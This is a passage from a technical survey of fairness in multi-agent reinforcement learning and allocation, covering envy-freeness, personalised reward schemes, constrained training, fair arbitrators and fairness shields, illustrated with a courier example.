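Here $u$ is the joint action, $u^{i \leftrightarrow j}$ is $u$ with $i$'s and $j$'s actions exchanged, and $Q_i$ is agent $i$'s own expected return. Many cooperative methods learn only a value for the team, which would show whether the team gains from the swap but not whether Ana does. The training data may also not include such swaps, in which case the network's estimate is unreliable.

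*Fair Division Under Inaccurate Preferences* (2026) gives an algorithm for an allocator that knows each value only to within some error. Its bound on the largest envy grows with the number of items times that error. If two couriers share 200 jobs and each estimate can be off by 50p, an allocation that looks envy-free on the estimates could leave one courier with £100 of envy.

For whole policies, Do, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2021), in *Online certification of preference-based fairness for personalized recommender systems*, give a definition that allows a tolerance $\epsilon$:

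$$u_i(\pi_j) \le u_i(\pi_i) + \epsilon \quad \text{for all } i, j$$

where $u_i(\pi_j)$ is what user $i$ would get from the recommendations meant for user $j$. They estimate it by showing some users other people's recommendations, which requires access to the system's internals. Any number of users can receive the same item, so this test takes nothing away from user $j$, and giving everyone their favourite items is automatically envy-free.

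Couriers compete for the same jobs, so Ana's measured envy depends on what Ben does while she uses his policy. Suppose Ben works the station, which has £90 of work in an evening, and Ana works the suburbs, which have £40. If Ana copies Ben's policy while he keeps it, they split the station's work and she earns £45, so her envy is £5. If they exchange policies, she earns £90 and her envy is £50. The exchange is closer to Foley's idea of changing places, but a specification has to state which comparison it uses.

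It also has to state how much the other couriers may adjust. A simulation can hold Chloe's actions fixed or let her agent react with its existing policy. It could also retrain all three agents after the swap, but then the division might change simply because training went differently.

### When other people's shares matter

*Tight Asymptotic Bounds for Fair Division With Externalities* (Connor, Narayan and colleagues, 2026) studies agents who care about what others receive. Agent $i$ envies agent $j$ if $i$ would prefer the allocation with their two shares swapped. *Externalities in Chore Division* (2023) also describes a stronger condition, *swap stability*, under which no agent would gain from any two agents swapping shares. An allocation would violate it if, for example, Chloe wanted Ana and Ben to swap shares because Ben would then stop competing with her.

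*Fairness Concepts for Indivisible Items with Externalities* (2021) points out that removing an item, as EF1 does, can increase envy when items have externalities. In CleanUp, where apples grow only if someone cleans the river, Ana may gain more when Ben cleans than when she does. If the cleaning is part of Ben's share, removing it makes the rest of his share more attractive to her compared with her own.

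Connor and colleagues prove that an EF1 allocation may not exist here, even if every value is 0 or 1. With $n$ agents, the number of items that must be set aside to eliminate envy can grow in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$, and an efficient algorithm always finds an allocation that stays within that rate. Their model assumes that values add up across items. A courier's shift is more complex because one job determines who is near the next.

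### Steering agents with personalised rewards

The most complete theory of envy-free rewards leaves out these interactions. *Envy-free Policy Teaching to Multiple Agents* (Gan, Majumdar and colleagues, 2022) considers a teacher who wants every agent to follow one target policy $\pi^*$. The agents face the same states, actions and transition probabilities, but each has its own reward function and discount factor. The teacher adjusts agent $i$'s reward by $\delta_i(s,a)$, a bonus or penalty for taking action $a$ in state $s$. A scheme of adjustments is *feasible* if, in every state, each agent's Q-value for the target action is at least $\epsilon$ higher than for any other action.

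One agent may need a bonus to follow the policy while another would follow it anyway. Paying only the first is cheapest, but the second may then feel cheated. Let $\rho_i(\pi, \delta_j)$ be agent $i$'s expected return from policy $\pi$ under agent $j$'s adjustments. Gan and colleagues define three standards, from weakest to strongest:

- *Weak envy-freeness*: $\rho_i(\pi^*, \delta_i) \ge \rho_i(\pi^*, \delta_j)$ for every pair. No agent would get more from another's adjustments while following the target policy.
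- *Envy-freeness*: $\rho_i(\pi^*, \delta_i) \ge \max_\pi \rho_i(\pi, \delta_j)$ for every pair. No agent would get more from another's adjustments even if it could then behave as it liked.
- *Strong envy-freeness*: $\delta_i = \delta_j$ for every pair, so all agents get the same adjustments.

Ordinary envy-freeness also removes any reason to lie about preferences, because an agent that pretended to be another agent would get a scheme it likes no better than its own.

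If the teacher can use penalties, a solution always exists. Suppose all original rewards lie between $-h$ and $h$. The teacher leaves the target action alone and gives every other action the adjustment

$$-\max_i \frac{2h}{1-\gamma_i} - \epsilon$$

An agent's original return can differ by at most $2h/(1-\gamma_i)$ between any two policies, so a single penalty above this bound outweighs any gain from deviating. With rewards between −1 and 1 and a largest discount factor of 0.9, the penalty is just over 20. No agent ever incurs a penalty, and the scheme is strongly envy-free because all agents face the same penalties.

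That is a weak kind of fairness, because a firm could threaten all its couriers with the same fine for disobeying and the scheme would pass however unequal their earnings were. Gan and colleagues acknowledge that their definitions cover only the adjustments and don't apply if overall rewards are the main concern.

### Why bonuses alone can fail

A firm may be able to pay bonuses but not impose fines. Gan and colleagues show that a weakly envy-free scheme may then be impossible, even for two agents with the same original rewards. In their example, one agent is patient, with a discount factor of 0.9, and the other is impatient, with 0.5. Each starts in state X or state Y with equal probability and has two actions:

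- *Stay on target* pays nothing. In X it leaves the agent in X, and in Y it ends the process.
- *Switch* pays 1 and moves the agent from X to Y or from Y to X.

The teacher wants both agents always to stay on target. An agent can collect a bonus $x$ at every step for staying on target in X, and a bonus $y$ once for staying on target in Y. The patient agent values the repeated bonus at $10x$, and the impatient agent values it at $2x$.

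Both agents are easy to teach separately. Bonuses of $(x, y) = (2, 20)$ work for the patient agent and $(2, 5)$ for the impatient one. The table shows each agent's expected return under both schemes, and what happens if the teacher raises the impatient agent's bonuses to $(5, 14)$ to remove its envy.

| Patient agent's bonuses | Impatient agent's bonuses | Patient agent values own; other's | Impatient agent values own; other's |
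|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 20) | (2, 5) | 20; 12.5 | 4.5; 12 |
| (2, 20) | (5, 14) | 20; 32 | 12; 12 |

The impatient agent no longer envies the patient one, but the patient agent now envies the impatient one. No other bonuses fix this. Write $(x_1, y_1)$ for the patient agent's bonuses and $(x_2, y_2)$ for the impatient agent's. Weak envy-freeness requires

$$10x_1 + y_1 \ge 10x_2 + y_2, \qquad 2x_2 + y_2 \ge 2x_1 + y_1$$

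Adding these inequalities gives $x_1 \ge x_2$, and the second inequality then gives $y_2 \ge y_1$. So the patient agent's repeated bonus must be at least as large as the impatient agent's, and the impatient agent's single bonus must be at least as large as the patient agent's.

Feasibility pulls the other way. In Y, the patient agent will switch to X to collect the repeated bonus unless $y_1 > 9x_1 + 1$. In X, the impatient agent will switch to Y for the single bonus unless $y_2 < 4x_2 - 2$. Together these give

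$$9x_1 + 1 < y_1 \le y_2 < 4x_2 - 2 \le 4x_1 - 2$$

so $x_1$ would have to be below −0.6, which is a penalty. If the teacher may use penalties, fining both agents slightly more than 1 for switching solves the problem.

The difficulty comes from differences in the agents' discount factors. Gan and colleagues prove that when all agents have the same discount factor, a scheme of identical bonuses always exists. Their construction gives a large, roughly constant bonus for each target action. If an action ends the process, the construction adds a lump sum worth all the bonuses that would have followed. In the example, two patient agents could both receive $(2, 20)$. A designer can usually give software agents the same discount factor, because it is a training setting, but can't set the patience of people responding to bonuses.

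### The cheapest scheme and the price of fairness

The teacher can find the cheapest fair scheme with *convex optimisation*, which standard software can do efficiently. The unknowns are the adjustments and the target policy's V-values (the values of states) and Q-values. Linear equations link these values, and linear inequalities express feasibility. For weak envy-freeness, the program adds a set of values $V_{ij}$ for every pair, which stand for agent $i$'s returns under agent $j$'s adjustments. Agent $i$'s average value from the starting states must be at least as high under its own adjustments as under agent $j$'s. For ordinary envy-freeness, $V_{ij}(s)$ must also be at least $Q_{ij}(s,a)$ for every action, so that it covers the best possible deviation.

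This works when the program can list every state. With thirty agents, it needs 870 extra tables of values, each covering all states and actions, so it can't be used on the large problems that call for neural networks.

Gan and colleagues measure the *price of fairness* as the minimum cost of a fair scheme divided by the minimum cost of a feasible scheme. The table shows how its worst case grows with the number of agents $n$, the number of state-action pairs $m$, and $\Lambda$, an upper bound on $1/(1-\gamma_i)$.

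| Allowed adjustments | Weak envy-freeness | Ordinary or strong envy-freeness |
|---|---|---|
| Bonuses and penalties | $\Lambda\sqrt{m}$ | $\Lambda n\sqrt{m}$ |
| Bonuses only, equal discount factors | $\Lambda n\sqrt{m}$ | $\Lambda^2 n\sqrt{m}$ |

Raising the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.99 raises $\Lambda$ from 10 to 100. For ordinary envy-freeness with bonuses only, this makes the worst-case price a hundred times larger. In the hard cases behind these bounds, only one agent needs a bonus, for one action. Giving the others the same bonus would tempt them to leave the target policy to reach it, so the teacher also has to change the rewards in many other states.

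The cost of each agent's scheme is the square root of the sum of its squared adjustments over all states and actions, including actions the agent never takes. It therefore includes fines that are never incurred, and it counts each bonus once, no matter how often the agent collects it.

The largest limitation is that each agent acts in a separate copy of the environment, so its return depends only on its own policy. In this setup, Ana's bonus for working the station can't reduce Ben's earnings there. Some of the method might still apply in a shared environment if all the other couriers kept to the target policy, since each agent would then face a single-agent problem. But that would cover only one courier deviating at a time and wouldn't settle who gets the station.

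### Learning what people value

So far the allocator has known everyone's valuations, at least roughly. In *Honor Among Bandits* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2024), it learns them while it allocates. $T$ items arrive one by one, each of a random type, and the allocator must immediately give each item to one of $n$ players. Player $i$ values items of type $k$ at $\mu_{ik}$ on average. The allocator sees a player's value for an item only if that player receives it. A food bank faces this problem when a new food pantry opens and nobody knows yet what its visitors need.

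The allocator chooses $X_{ik}$, the probability that player $i$ gets an item of type $k$. *Envy-freeness in expectation* requires, at every step and for every pair,

$$\sum_k X_{ik}\,\mu_{ik} \ge \sum_k X_{jk}\,\mu_{ik}$$

Both sides of each condition depend on player $i$'s values. If these values were known, each condition would be linear in the probabilities, and a linear program would find the envy-free rule with the highest total value. *Regret* is the total value lost compared with that rule.

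Their algorithm, *explore-then-commit*, has three stages:

1. For about the first $T^{2/3}$ items, it gives every player the same chance. Nobody can envy an identical lottery, so this is fair whatever the values are.
2. It averages the observed values and puts a margin of error around each average.
3. It finds the rule with the highest estimated total that is envy-free for every set of values within those margins, and uses that rule for all remaining items.

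With probability at least $1 - 1/T$, the algorithm is envy-free in expectation throughout and has regret of order $T^{2/3}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. Procaccia and colleagues prove that requiring fairness for all plausible values doesn't greatly increase regret, because there is always a nearly optimal rule under which any two players either get identical lotteries or have some slack before envy appears.

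No algorithm can do much better. Suppose one player values two types of item at 2 and 3, and the other values both at 1. The best envy-free rule gives the first type to the second player and the second type to the first. If the second player instead values the second type at 1.01, this rule creates a little envy, and removing it requires giving that player about 0.5% of those items. Telling 1 from 1.01 takes on the order of 10,000 noisy observations, which is $T^{2/3}$ when $T$ is a million items. Each observation requires giving the second player an item that the first values at 3.

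The guarantee is limited in practice because the constant in the regret bound for envy-freeness grows exponentially with the number of players. It also concerns expected rather than realised envy. In this setting, no algorithm can keep realised envy below order $\sqrt{T}$ with high probability, and rules that are envy-free in expectation come within a logarithmic factor of this bound.

Proportionality can be learned with less regret than envy-freeness, depending on how the values are scaled. Procaccia and colleagues prove a $T^{2/3}$ lower bound on regret for both criteria. Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Improved Regret Bounds for Online Fair Division with Bandit Learning*, reduce the rate for proportionality to $\sqrt{T}$ by assuming that each player's average values across item types add up to 1. They also prove that the lower bound for envy-freeness remains $T^{2/3}$ under this assumption,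 up to a logarithmic factor. For $T$ = 1,000,000 items, the two rates are 1,000 and 10,000.

The improvement matters only in very long runs. Their bound includes a factor of $n^5 m^3$, where $m$ is now the number of item types. With three players and three types, that factor is 6,561, so for a million items the bound exceeds the total value that could be lost. The algorithm's running time also grows exponentially with the number of players and types.

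Other methods need less information. Bhattacharya, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Active Learning for Fair and Stable Online Allocations*, collect feedback from only one or a few agents per period. They use upper and lower estimates of envy to choose both the allocation and whom to ask. Their total loss relative to the lowest achievable maximum envy grows more slowly than the number of periods. In *Learning Fair Allocation of Indivisible Items from Limited Feedback* (2026), the algorithm proposes an allocation and learns of only one pair of agents for whom it violates EF1, as a firm might from a complaint.

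### Envy from the order of arrival

Learning on a live system can itself create unfairness, because later agents benefit from the risks that earlier ones take. *Envious Explore and Exploit* (Ben-Porat, Gafni and Markovetzki, 2025) measures this unfairness as the largest difference in total rewards between agents. The agents in its model have identical preferences, so envy and inequality are the same there.

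In their main example, recast for couriers, two kitchens each have a quality score between 0 and 1, with every score equally likely. The scores change daily but stay the same all day. The first courier always tries kitchen 1. If its score is at least 1/2, the second courier goes there too, and otherwise the second courier tries kitchen 2. The first courier averages 1/2 and the second averages

$$\tfrac12 \times \tfrac34 + \tfrac12 \times \tfrac12 = \tfrac58$$

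If the same courier goes first every day, the expected gap after 1,200 days is 150. If the order is random each day, the gap has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10. In general, envy under random order grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds.

The system can reduce envy further by encouraging whoever is ahead to go first. If this makes the better-off agent in any pair more likely, by a fixed margin, to arrive before the other, expected envy stays below a limit that doesn't depend on the number of rounds. This works only if later arrivals do better on average and the system has every agent's running total. It also assumes that several agents can use the same option without reducing its value, but a second courier at a kitchen may find no orders left.

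A firm that trains its agents entirely in a simulator avoids this problem during training, because the experiments don't harm real couriers. The problem returns if the agents keep learning after deployment.

### Neural networks trained on envy

At least one 2026 method trains a neural network directly on envy. Jiang, El Husseini and colleagues (2026), in *Trading Utility for Dynamic Fairness in Multiple Resource Division with Sequential Demand*, consider users who arrive one at a time at a shared computing cluster and state how much processing power, memory and so on they need. A user's utility is the smallest fraction of any stated need that the allocation meets. After $k$ users have arrived, the envy loss is

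$$\ell_{\text{envy}} = \frac{1}{k^2} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \sum_{j=1}^{k} \max\big(u_i(A_j) - u_i(A_i),\, 0\big)$$

where $A_j$ is user $j$'s allocation. The allocator can calculate what any user would get from any allocation, so the off-diagonal entries cost nothing. For example, suppose one user needs processing and memory in the ratio 1 to 0.5 and receives 0.4 and 0.2, for a utility of 0.4. Another user's allocation of 0.3 and 0.6 would give the first user only 0.3, so there is no envy. With the rule known, Jiang and colleagues can use ordinary supervised training instead of reinforcement learning.

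The envy loss is also zero if everyone gets nothing, so it can encourage levelling down just as an equality penalty can. Jiang and colleagues therefore add a loss for giving users less than an equal split would, and another for leaving resources idle. They trained models with 70 combinations of weights on records from Alibaba and Microsoft clusters. Models with less envy generally had lower utility, with correlations between 0.89 and 0.97. Some conflict is unavoidable because, by a 2013 theorem that Jiang and colleagues cite, no such allocator can guarantee both envy-freeness and the use of at least $k/N$ of some resource by the time the $k$-th of $N$ users has arrived.

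Other neural allocators, such as *FAIRFORMER* (2026) and *Learning Fair and Preferable Allocations through Neural Network* (2024), also take known valuations as input. *EF1-Constrained Nash Social Welfare with Identical Additive Valuations* (2026) does use reinforcement learning, with PPO, and keeps the allocation EF1 after every item. But its agents all value items identically, so knowing one agent's valuations is enough to know everyone's.

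If valuations come from people's own reports, those people also need a reason to report truthfully. Dehghan, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Strategyproof Deep Reinforcement Learning for Online Resource Allocation*, build this incentive into the network. Reporting a higher value can never reduce someone's chance of acceptance, and asking for more resources can never increase it. Anyone accepted pays the lowest value they could have reported and still been accepted, so exaggerating brings no gain. In one test, the network achieved 97.8% of an upper limit on total welfare, against 89.0% for first come, first served. The design discourages false inputs to an envy calculation, but it doesn't limit envy.

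None of these methods trains decentralised agents to reduce envy in a shared environment, and the theory for doing so is missing. Nobody has shown that learned Q-values are accurate enough to evaluate swaps that rarely occur in training, or that training converges when every update changes the value of the other agents' shares. The cost of reducing envy in this setting is also unknown, because Gan and colleagues' bounds assume separate environments.

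Assigning roles by lottery can avoid envy in expectation without estimating any valuations. Suppose each of the three couriers' agents can play any role, and an equal draw at the start of every shift decides who works the station. Swapping two couriers' lotteries then changes nothing, because their odds are the same. The firm loses whatever it gained from matching couriers to the roles that suit them, and on any given evening Chloe may still wish she had drawn the station.

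## Enforcing fairness by constraint or at the moment of allocation

A developer can't tell from a penalty weight how fair the trained agents will be, as the 25 versions of Fair-PPO showed. The developer can instead state the required level of fairness as a *constraint*, such as a Jain index of at least 0.75, and have the training algorithm find the weight. The developer can also leave the agents as they are and correct the division when a central program allocates the jobs.

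### A penalty weight that training adjusts

Ekpo, Liur and colleagues (2025), in *AdaFair-MARL*, train a team on a shared task while requiring the Jain index of its workloads to reach a threshold τ. An agent's workload is the number of subtasks it has completed so far in the episode. The penalty weight λ, called a *Lagrange multiplier*, starts at zero, and training alternates between two updates:

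1. With λ fixed, the agents learn from the reward $r - \lambda(\tau - F(w))$, where $F(w)$ is the Jain index of the workloads. The extra term is a penalty below the threshold and a bonus above it.
2. The algorithm runs the new policies for some episodes and estimates the shortfall $\bar g$, a discounted sum of $\tau - F(w)$ over the steps of an episode. It then replaces λ with $\lambda + \eta \bar g$, but never lets it go below 0 or above a cap.

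In the experiments, the step size η is 0.01 and the cap is 20. An estimated shortfall of 0.25 adds 0.0025 to the weight λ, which keeps rising as long as the shortfall lasts. This slow response can make training oscillate. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a cycle in which the multiplier is too low while violations build up, then overshoots and makes the policies too cautious. The paper proposes adding a penalty on the squared violation, which takes effect immediately.

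Ekpo and colleagues prove that the set of acceptable workloads is *convex*, meaning that the average of any two acceptable workload lists is also acceptable. If the whole training problem were convex, and some policy met the constraint with room to spare, some value of λ would yield the best policy that meets the constraint. But training adjusts a neural network's parameters, not the workloads. Suppose one network sends Ana to the first task and Ben to the second, and another does the reverse. Both networks share the work equally, but a network with the average of their parameters might send Ana and Ben to the same task. The proof therefore doesn't extend to the parameters, as Ekpo and colleagues acknowledge. They can expect training only to reach a point where small changes to the parameters bring no further improvement, so experiments are needed to check whether the agents meet the threshold.

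### Reading the results as an auditor

In an experiment by Ekpo and colleagues, three simulated agents with different skills resuscitate a patient. They have to fetch a board, place it under the patient, give chest compressions, fetch a breathing mask and give rescue breaths, in that order. Each episode lasts 50 steps. The researchers trained every version with QMIX for 1.25 million steps on each of five seeds.

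| Version | Task success | Final λ | Mean Jain index | Episodes meeting the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.83 | 0 | 0.33 ± 0.10 | – |
| Fixed penalty | 0.87 | 10 | 0.43 ± 0.14 | – |
| Fixed penalty | 0.90 | 30 | 0.47 ± 0.12 | – |
| Threshold 0.55 | 0.93 | 3.6 ± 3.1 | 0.60 ± 0.28 | 1.00 |
| Threshold 0.65 | 0.90 | 5.6 ± 2.1 | 0.64 ± 0.02 | 1.00 |
| Threshold 0.75 | 0.90 | 7.4 ± 7.6 | 0.67 ± 0.24 | 0.99 |
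| Threshold 0.85 | 0.86 | 20.0 ± 0.0 | 0.93 ± 0.15 | 0.99 |

Every fairer version completed the task at least as often as the version with no penalty, but the fixed penalties still left the work very unevenly divided.

The last two columns are inconsistent. Ekpo and colleagues define the last one as the proportion of evaluation episodes with an index at or above the threshold. If 99% of episodes reached 0.75, the mean index would be at least 0.74, but the reported mean is 0.67. At the 0.65 threshold, every episode reportedly passed, yet the mean is 0.64. At the 0.55 threshold, the mean of 0.60 is possible, but the reported standard deviation is too large, because values between 0.55 and 1 with that mean can't have a standard deviation much above 0.14.

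The two columns therefore can't measure the same thing. They may count different actions or come from different episodes. An auditor with each agent's task count for every episode could recompute both columns in minutes. Until someone does, the 99% isn't good evidence that the agents met the threshold. The column with the 99% also can't show that the adaptive method does better than the fixed penalties, because it has no entries for them. Those entries could be calculated from the same task counts.

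A smaller problem is that the first row's mean of 0.33 leaves almost no room for a spread of 0.10, since the index can't fall below 1/3 with three agents. Some of the recorded values must be below that minimum, perhaps because the code records 0 when nobody has completed anything.

At the 0.85 threshold, λ finished at its cap of 20 in all five runs. A multiplier normally stops rising once the agents meet the constraint, so this suggests that the algorithm was still measuring a shortfall but couldn't raise the penalty any further, which leaves the method applying a fixed penalty of 20.

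That sign and the high final index of 0.93 could both be right, though they seem to conflict. The index is always 1/3 after the first completed subtask and at most 2/3 after the second. The discounted sum gives these early steps the most weight, and perfect equality later exceeds the threshold by only 0.15 per step. The agents could therefore finish most episodes with an even workload and still fail the constraint that the algorithm uses in training.

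The index of 0.93 with a penalty weight stuck at 20 is also strange, because fixed weights of 10 and 30 reached only 0.43 and 0.47. The size of the weight can't explain this. The cause might be the gradual increase in λ or a difference in how the two methods calculate the penalty. Training with the same formula and a fixed weight of 20 would help separate these explanations.

### When the average passes and a shift fails

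A constraint can permit very unfair runs even when training satisfies it exactly, because it applies to an average. Suppose the three couriers share the work equally in five shifts out of eight, and one courier gets all of it in the other three shifts. The average Jain index is 5/8 × 1 + 3/8 × 1/3 = 0.75, which meets a threshold of 0.75.

*Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs* (2026) distinguishes two ways of adding up violations over training episodes. *Soft violation* lets surpluses cancel shortfalls, while *hard violation* counts only the shortfalls. Soft violation can stay at zero while hard violation grows in proportion to the number of episodes. For the couriers, the soft total over 800 shifts would be 0 and the hard total 125. Anyone who reports "no cumulative violation" should say which total they used.

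A developer who cares about individual shifts can constrain a probability instead, for example by requiring an index of at least 0.75 in 95% of shifts. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares the two kinds of constraint and notes that they aren't equivalent, although a suitable cost function can make a limit on an average imply a limit on a probability. One such function assigns a cost of 1 to any shift below the threshold and 0 to any other, and the developer limits the average cost to 0.05. But an index of 0.74 then gets the same cost as one of 0.34, so the cost gives the agents little to learn from.

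The agents also need to know how the shift is going. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) gives the policy the time step and the remaining budget, and trains it toward a stricter limit than the real one to leave room for errors.

### Who bears a shared constraint

A constraint on the whole team doesn't specify which agent should change its behaviour to meet it. In *Who Bears the Burden?*, Cao, Fu and colleagues (2026) give the example of two delivery robots that meet in a narrow corridor. Either could give way, but one is carrying an urgent package.

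The LiRA method keeps one multiplier λ for the team and gives each of the $N$ agents a share $\rho_i$ of the penalty, with shares that add up to 1. Agent $i$ trains with the penalty weight $N\lambda\rho_i$. If λ is 2 and three agents have shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, their weights are 3, 1.8 and 1.2, whereas equal shares would give each agent a weight of 2. To choose the shares, LiRA runs a few trial updates on a copy of the current policies, estimates how the shares affect the team's reward, adjusts the shares and discards the trial updates.

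In four simulated tasks with between 3 and 400 agents, LiRA raised average welfare by up to 29% over equal shares and over separate multipliers. But these tests define welfare as the sum of rewards, so the method tends to put the burden on whichever agent can carry it with the smallest loss to the total, even if that agent is already the worst off. A developer could replace the sum with one of the welfare functions described earlier, though Cao and colleagues didn't test this. The shares are still explicit numbers, so an auditor can see which agents training put the most pressure on.

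### Correcting the values that the arbitrator uses

All these methods change what the agents learn. With a central arbitrator, a developer can leave the agents alone. Kumar and Yeoh call their version of this approach GIFF (General Incentives-based Framework for Fairness). It needs no training beyond the agents' ordinary Q-values, and it has five steps:

1. Each agent sends the arbitrator its Q-value $Q_i(a)$ for every action $a$ open to it.
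2. The arbitrator calculates the *fairness gain* $\Delta F_i(a)$. This is how much the fairness score of the payoff vector would rise if agent $i$'s payoff grew by $Q_i(a)$ and nobody else's changed.
3. It compares that gain with the average gain if one of the other agents took the same action instead. It multiplies the difference by how much better the action is than agent $i$'s worst option. The result, $C_i(a)$, is negative when others would benefit more in fairness terms.
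4. It combines the three numbers into a modified value:

$$Q_i'(a) = (1-\beta)\,Q_i(a) + \beta\,\big(\Delta F_i(a) + \delta\, C_i(a)\big)$$

5. It picks the feasible assignment with the highest total modified value, using the same optimisation as before.

The weight β sets the balance between total reward and fairness, and δ sets the strength of the correction in the third step. Some fairness scores, including α-fairness, rise whenever any agent gains. Without the correction, giving a job to even a well-off agent counts as a fairness gain, so the fairness term does little to make the arbitrator pass that agent over.

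The earlier courier example shows this. Ana valued job 1, job 2 and waiting at 12, 9 and 4, Ben at 11, 5 and 3, and Chloe at 8, 7 and 5. The arbitrator gave job 1 to Ben and job 2 to Ana, and Chloe waited. Suppose that Ana, Ben and Chloe have already earned £40, £20 and £10, and that the fairness score is the sum of the logarithms of their payoffs, with β = 0.9 and δ = 0.5.

For Ana and job 2, the fairness gain is ln(49/40) = 0.20. The average gain for Ben and Chloe from the same job is 0.38, so the difference for Ana is −0.17. Job 2 is worth 5 more to Ana than waiting, so her correction is −0.87. Her modified value is 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × (0.20 − 0.5 × 0.87) = 0.69. For Chloe and job 2, the gain is ln(17/10) = 0.53, the correction is +0.64, and the modified value is 1.46. The same steps give the rest of the table.

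| | Job 1 | Job 2 | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| Ben | 1.54 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| Chloe | 1.65 | 1.46 | 0.86 |

The best assignment now gives job 1 to Ben and job 2 to Chloe while Ana waits. Its modified total is about 3.5, compared with about 3.1 for the old assignment. The change lowers the total of the original Q-values from 25 to 22. With δ = 0.5, the arbitrator switches to this fairer assignment once β exceeds about 0.80, whereas β would have to exceed 0.994 with no correction.

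Kumar and Yeoh prove that, for several fairness scores, the sum of the individual fairness gains never exceeds the team's true gain, and that raising β never lowers this sum. The proofs cover a single round of allocation and assume exact Q-values. They also leave out the correction, so they don't cover the setting used here.

### Ride-sharing, homelessness prevention and one job

Kumar and Yeoh tested GIFF in three simulations. The ride-sharing simulation used 1,000 vehicles and real requests made in Manhattan between 8 a.m. and noon on one day. Fairness for passengers meant similar service rates across pairs of neighbourhoods, and fairness for drivers meant similar numbers of trips. GIFF generally gave up less service for a given gain in fairness than Simple Incentives, an earlier method designed for ride-sharing. At high fairness weights, one variant of Simple Incentives left drivers' trips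 more uneven than making no fairness adjustment. For passengers, the best versions of the two methods performed about equally.

In the homelessness test, the arbitrator assigned each household to one of four forms of help. The data included estimates of each household's probability of becoming homeless again under each form. Kumar and Yeoh repeated the test for 38 household features, such as race or family size, each time trying to even out the average probability between groups. For 90% of the features, GIFF could reduce the Gini index by 60%.

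That index can also fall when everyone does worse. If two groups have probabilities of 10% and 20%, adding 10 percentage points to both lowers the index by 40%. Kumar and Yeoh therefore report the improvement alongside the *price of fairness*, here the new total probability divided by the old one (1.67 in this example). Both figures use predicted outcomes, since GIFF was not used to allocate help to any household.

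The third test was the earlier example of four agents who share one job. With the α-fair score, GIFF came close to the best equal split, which totals 96, when δ was about 0.1. With the generalised Gini function, the correction began to matter at about 0.3, and setting both β and δ high brought back wasteful turn-taking. Kumar and Yeoh found the good settings by trying many combinations. This is easy in a simulator, but in a live system each trial would affect real people.

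### Learning the fairness value as well

GIFF estimates effects on fairness from Q-values that the agents learned for another purpose, whereas DECAF trains agents to predict those effects directly. In *Learning Fairness in Multi-agent Systems with Distributed-Evaluation, Centralized-Allocation*, Kumar and Yeoh (2026) give each agent a second reward, and these rewards add up to the change in the fairness score after each allocation. When the score is the variance of payoffs, each agent's second reward depends only on its own payoff and the average, so the arbitrator needs to send only one extra number.

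Kumar and Yeoh compare three variants. The results are from two of their five simulated environments, a version of the shared job in which agents move around a grid and a version of the Matthew effect game. Each result is for the fairness weight they selected for that variant.

| Variant | What it learns | β adjustable after training | Grid job: total; lowest payoff | Matthew effect: total; lowest payoff |
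|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | One value that mixes reward and fairness | No | 88.4; 17.0 | 140.0; 3.6 |
| Split | Separate values for reward and fairness | Yes | 88.6; 18.1 | 108.1; 8.9 |
| Fair-only | A fairness value to add to an existing reward model | Yes | 61.7; 13.1 | 85.5; 5.1 |

In the Matthew effect game, the selected weight was 0.2 for the joint variant and 0.5 for the others, so part of the difference comes from the weight. The fair-only variant probably did worse because its reward model was learned from agents that ignored fairness. Once fairness changes the allocations, that model has to estimate rewards in situations that were rare in its training data.

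Kumar and Yeoh recommend the split variant in most cases, the joint one when the trade-off will never change, and the fair-only one when someone else supplies the reward model. With the split and fair-only variants, an operator can also explain any decision by showing how much of an action's score came from expected reward and how much from fairness.

DECAF also starts each episode with small random payoffs. Otherwise agents could learn to do nothing, because the variance is zero when every payoff is zero.

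### What a fair arbitrator depends on

The main argument for putting fairness in the arbitrator is that the agents don't have to be fair. Ana's agent can keep maximising her earnings, which matters if it belongs to Ana or to a rival firm. The rule can also be inspected, as long as the log includes β, δ and the payoffs so far. With GIFF, the operator can change β overnight without retraining anything.

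Every agent has to communicate with the arbitrator in every round, and if the arbitrator fails, no agent gets a job. The optimisation can also take too long when actions use several resources at once. GIFF can reduce communication by letting each agent assume that the others value an action the same way it does, but this removes information that the correction needs.

Its greatest weakness is that it depends on the reported values. In the worked example, if Ana's agent reported 13 for job 2 instead of 9, the arbitrator would give her the job and Chloe would wait. DECAF has the same problem, and Kumar and Yeoh state that their results assume truthful agents. An honest mistake of the same size would have the same effect, and the logged calculation would still be correct. An auditor therefore needs to redo the arithmetic and also compare the reported values with what couriers later earned.

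### Shields that overrule decisions

A *shield* is a separate program that checks each decision before it takes effect and sometimes changes it. *Fairness Shields* (Cano, Henzinger and colleagues, 2024) presents shields for yes-or-no decisions about people who arrive one at a time, such as loan applicants. The shield receives the applicant's group, the recommended decision and the cost of changing it. It needs no information about how the decision-maker works.

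Suppose that after 100 decisions the acceptance rates of two groups may differ by at most 10 percentage points. The shield plans backwards, assigning an infinite penalty to every final tally that breaks the limit and zero to the rest. For each earlier tally and each possible applicant, it computes whether accepting or rejecting has the lower expected penalty. Each tally contains only four counts, the number of applicants and the number of acceptances in each group, so planning for 100 decisions takes about a second.

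The shield enforces the limit in every run, not just on average. In tests on four standard datasets, classifiers without a shield broke the limit in 44% of cases for group parity and 65% for *equal opportunity*, which compares acceptance rates among qualified people only. With a shield, they never broke it at the end of the period. Accuracy usually fell slightly, but for equal opportunity on a German credit dataset it fell by over 50 percentage points.

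A limit that holds in each period can still fail overall. Suppose one man and nine women apply in the first week and all are rejected, then nine men and one woman apply in the second week and all are accepted. There is no gap in either week, but over the two weeks 90% of the men and 10% of the women were accepted. Cano and colleagues' *dynamic* shields address this by replanning each period using the whole history. They met the limit in every test run, although the formal guarantee requires enough people from each group to appear.

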